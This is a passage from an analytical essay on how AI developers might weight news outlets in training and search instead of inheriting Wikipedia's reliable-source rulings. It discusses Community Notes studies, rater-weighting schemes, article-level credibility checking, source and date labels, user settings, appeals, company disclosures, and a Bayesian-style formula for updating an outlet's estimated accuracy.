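Agreement is also hardest to reach on the subjects where outlet ratings are most disputed. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared, more often when they were about health or politics. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the method can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear. A developer that treated lack of agreement as a sign of unreliability would penalise outlets for covering divisive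 subjects.

How this affects which sources contributors choose is less clear. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes citing high-quality websites drew more polarised ratings, while notes citing politically unbiased ones drew less polarised ratings. Contributors may save their best sources for the most heated disputes, which would explain the first result even if raters don't dislike good sources. A system that rewards agreement could still favour bland outlets over accurate ones.

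Notes also can't correct what nobody writes about, a limitation that *Community Notes* (2025) compares to Wikipedia's. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, according to *Fact-check?* (2026), so a developer who used displayed notes as evidence about newspapers would find corrections but no confirmations. The most closely watched newspapers could then look the least reliable.

AI could write more notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months. Politically moderate raters scored its 1,614 notes about ten percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. But raters were judging helpfulness, and more notes don't guarantee more agreement. A developer that trained a new model on AI-written notes would also pass on the note-writing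 model's choice of sources.

### Raters who follow the majority

A developer that gives more influence to raters with a good record will encourage people to conform if it measures that record by agreement with the group. In September 2022, X began tying permission to write notes to how often a contributor's ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

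Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method estimates how each person would normally rate a note, given their generosity and politics, then measures how much their actual ratings vary around that estimate. A rater's weight is one divided by the variance, so someone with a variance of 0.04 has four times the weight of someone with 0.16. Disagreeing with the majority doesn't lower a rater's weight. The method predicted ratings better than X's method, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and a rater can be consistently wrong. A developer using it with a pool of newspaper raters would still need to check some articles against the facts.

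Laprevotte suggests limiting discretion in a different way, by holding a platform to its own past decisions. Subject to some safeguards, the proposed rule would publish a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Of the ratings that X had requested from users at random, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published.

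Adapted to newspapers, the rule would prevent a developer from giving an outlet less weight than another if it does at least as well on every published measure. This would make it harder for the developer to make an exception for an outlet it disliked. However, mistakes in past decisions carry forward, and such rules can be easier to exploit. With Laprevotte's rule added to X's system, five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

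### Checking articles instead of reputations

A developer could avoid outlet labels by examining what an outlet publishes. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a program that reads a site's articles without being given its name. A language model checks each article against Google search results and looks for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Recent articles count for more:

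weight of an article = 1 / (years older than the site's newest article + 1)

The program then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high. It agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on 88% of 300 sites. On 60 sites with articles that were unlikely to be in the underlying model's training data, it agreed on 92%, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5 using what it had learned about the sites in training. The date weighting also brought the program's factuality rating of CNET into line with Media Bias/Fact Check's, an encouraging sign for rating outlets whose quality has changed.

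The program's mistakes came from small samples. In the errors that Eldifrawi and colleagues analysed, every misjudged site had fewer than eight articles. The program rated Fox News highly credible because the dataset contained only one of its articles, which was neutral and accurate. Another site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The program misjudged the 2025 article, which had ten times the weight of each of the others.

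But Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings served as the correct answers, so the results mostly show that the program can reproduce one rater's verdicts from articles. It also counts political bias against a site, which Wikipedia's rules do not. If the search results rank established newspapers first, a small outlet's true exclusive may look unsupported.

Rating an outlet from a language model's answers about it takes less work but is circular. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 with 18 questions about each outlet and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings 81% of the time and did better on popular and American outlets. If GPT-3.5 had learned an outlet's reputation from Wikipedia, the resulting rating would repeat Wikipedia's judgment.

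A developer could check a random sample of articles from each outlet and reserve closer fact-checking for exclusives, where a single label for the whole outlet does the most harm. Checking every article isn't realistic. Four model checks on each of the 25,141 articles in Eldifrawi and colleagues' dataset come to more than 100,000 checks, and a training corpus can have billions of pages.

### Keeping the source and date

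Labelling each training document with its origin leaves the developer little discretion, because an address and a date are facts rather than ratings. The Chinese developer StepFun already does something similar. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report, describes putting a label with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training document.

Including source information in training text adds negligible overhead, as Gao and colleagues found with web addresses. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping this information when training on news, and suggests adding publication dates. With dates, a model could in principle learn to treat CNET's articles from 2019 and 2023 differently, or to distinguish the two newspapers that have used dailymail.com.

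Labels don't remove an inherited judgment, though, and they may strengthen it, because a model that can identify the Daily Mail's articles can also apply the newspaper's reputation to them more consistently. Labels are also easy to fake. Gao and colleagues improved their model's score on a common-sense test by putting factquizmaster.com, an address they had made up, in front of the questions. The invented site had no record of accuracy, so the model was responding to what the name suggested.

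### Repetition and missing stories

Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning method deals with false stories that gain influence through copying. They trained a copy of a small Gemma model on pairs of prompts, one with repeated information and one without. The copy learned to answer both prompts the way the original model answered the one without repetition. The training took only 1,500 pairs of conflicting facts.

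The method is designed to preserve the model's existing source preferences, including any it inherited from Wikipedia, but it did so imperfectly. The preference for government information over information with no source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, while the preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 to 9.1. It is unclear how the model would treat real news, where two similar reports may be copies or may come from reporters who each confirmed the story. Schuster and colleagues don't propose a correct ranking to train towards, and write that no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" exists.

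A developer could instead add material that the rules leave out. The safest additions are exclusives that other outlets later confirmed, such as the National Enquirer's report on John Edwards, but the corpus usually already contains the confirmed story. Court records, company filings and local newspapers would probably add more, since they cover subjects that appear in little of the model's other text. The developer would have to pay for licences and checking, and its choice of subjects could introduce a new slant. It could reasonably guard against this by choosing subjects at random from those with little coverage.

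### User settings and appeals

Khan and colleagues recommend letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. The setting should control the search and not just add an instruction to the prompt, because telling models to ignore outlets' names barely worked. If the software removes an outlet from the search results, the model never receives its pages. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict their web search tools to chosen domains, but this is not the same as a simple setting for every chatbot user.

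User settings take the decision away from the AI company, but they can't undo what the model learned in training. They also let people screen out accurate reporting they dislike. A sensible default would still matter, because most users probably won't change it.

Users can't set training weights themselves, so the nearest substitute is a way to appeal them. An appeal process needs a written reason for each decision, a way to present new evidence, and the power to reverse the result. Wikipedia's process has all three, and its editors reversed their decision on CounterPunch. A developer could publish the same information and have someone outside the team that set the weight review it. A successful appeal would take effect only in the next model. Publishers with lawyers would use the process most, so the developer should also review a random sample of small outlets that never complain.

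Outside review doesn't bind a company unless the company agrees to be bound. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned of risks in repressive countries and during some elections and conflicts. The opinion was advisory, so Meta could decide how much of it to follow. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta began testing the notes in sixteen Latin American countries that September. Meta announced that it had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, but Mündges points out that these figures reveal little about whether the notes work.

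### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have published more about political balance in answers than about how they choose sources. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test that puts roughly 500 questions to a model, worded from different political positions, and checks the answers for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage or the model expressing its own political opinions. The test excluded web search, which uses separate systems to select sources. The following month, Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the answers.

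These tests could miss a source preference. A chatbot might write equally good essays for and against a tax cut but take the facts for both from the same few newspapers.

Some published instructions for models mention sources. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to use diverse sources representing all parties and to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased. The two companies make nearly opposite assumptions about the press, and neither names specific outlets in these instructions.

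None of these documents states how much weight an outlet gets in training or search, or reports whether a model treats the same article differently under another newspaper's name. A company could test for that difference and publish the results without revealing any training data.

### Restored falsehoods and shared mistakes

Counterweighting can bring back errors that editors were right to exclude. The invented newspaper in the earlier example had 150 exclusives, half of them false. If each appears on one page, raising the paper from 0.2 to 1.2 passes adds 75 readings of true exclusives and 75 of false ones. Checking each exclusive would work much better. A checker that was right 90% of the time would keep about 68 of the true ones and let through about eight false ones. A developer's replacement for Wikipedia's judgment can also be worse than the original, as Grokipedia's sourcing shows.

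A different drawback of deferring to Wikipedia is that AI products can end up making the same mistakes. Suppose that three products each misjudge 10 outlets in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three misjudge a particular outlet is one in 1,000. If all three rely on the same list, the chance is one in ten, and someone who compares their answers will see no disagreement to make them suspicious. Khan and colleagues suggest that shared web data may be why different companies' models rank outlets similarly, so many products may already have some mistakes in common.

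A developer can take both objections seriously by starting from the site's ruling and moving away from it only as evidence accumulates:

estimated accuracy = (m × a + t) / (m + n)

A developer can estimate the share of an outlet's exclusives that are true as (am + t)/(m + n), where a is the accuracy that the ruling implies, m is the number of checks the developer considers the ruling to be worth, and t is the number of exclusives that fact-checkers find true after examining n of them. Suppose a is 50% and m is 20. Five true exclusives out of five would raise the estimate only to 60%, but 64 out of 80 would raise it to 74%. The developer has to choose m, and if m is large enough, almost no evidence will change the estimate much, so the developer should publish m before the checking begins.
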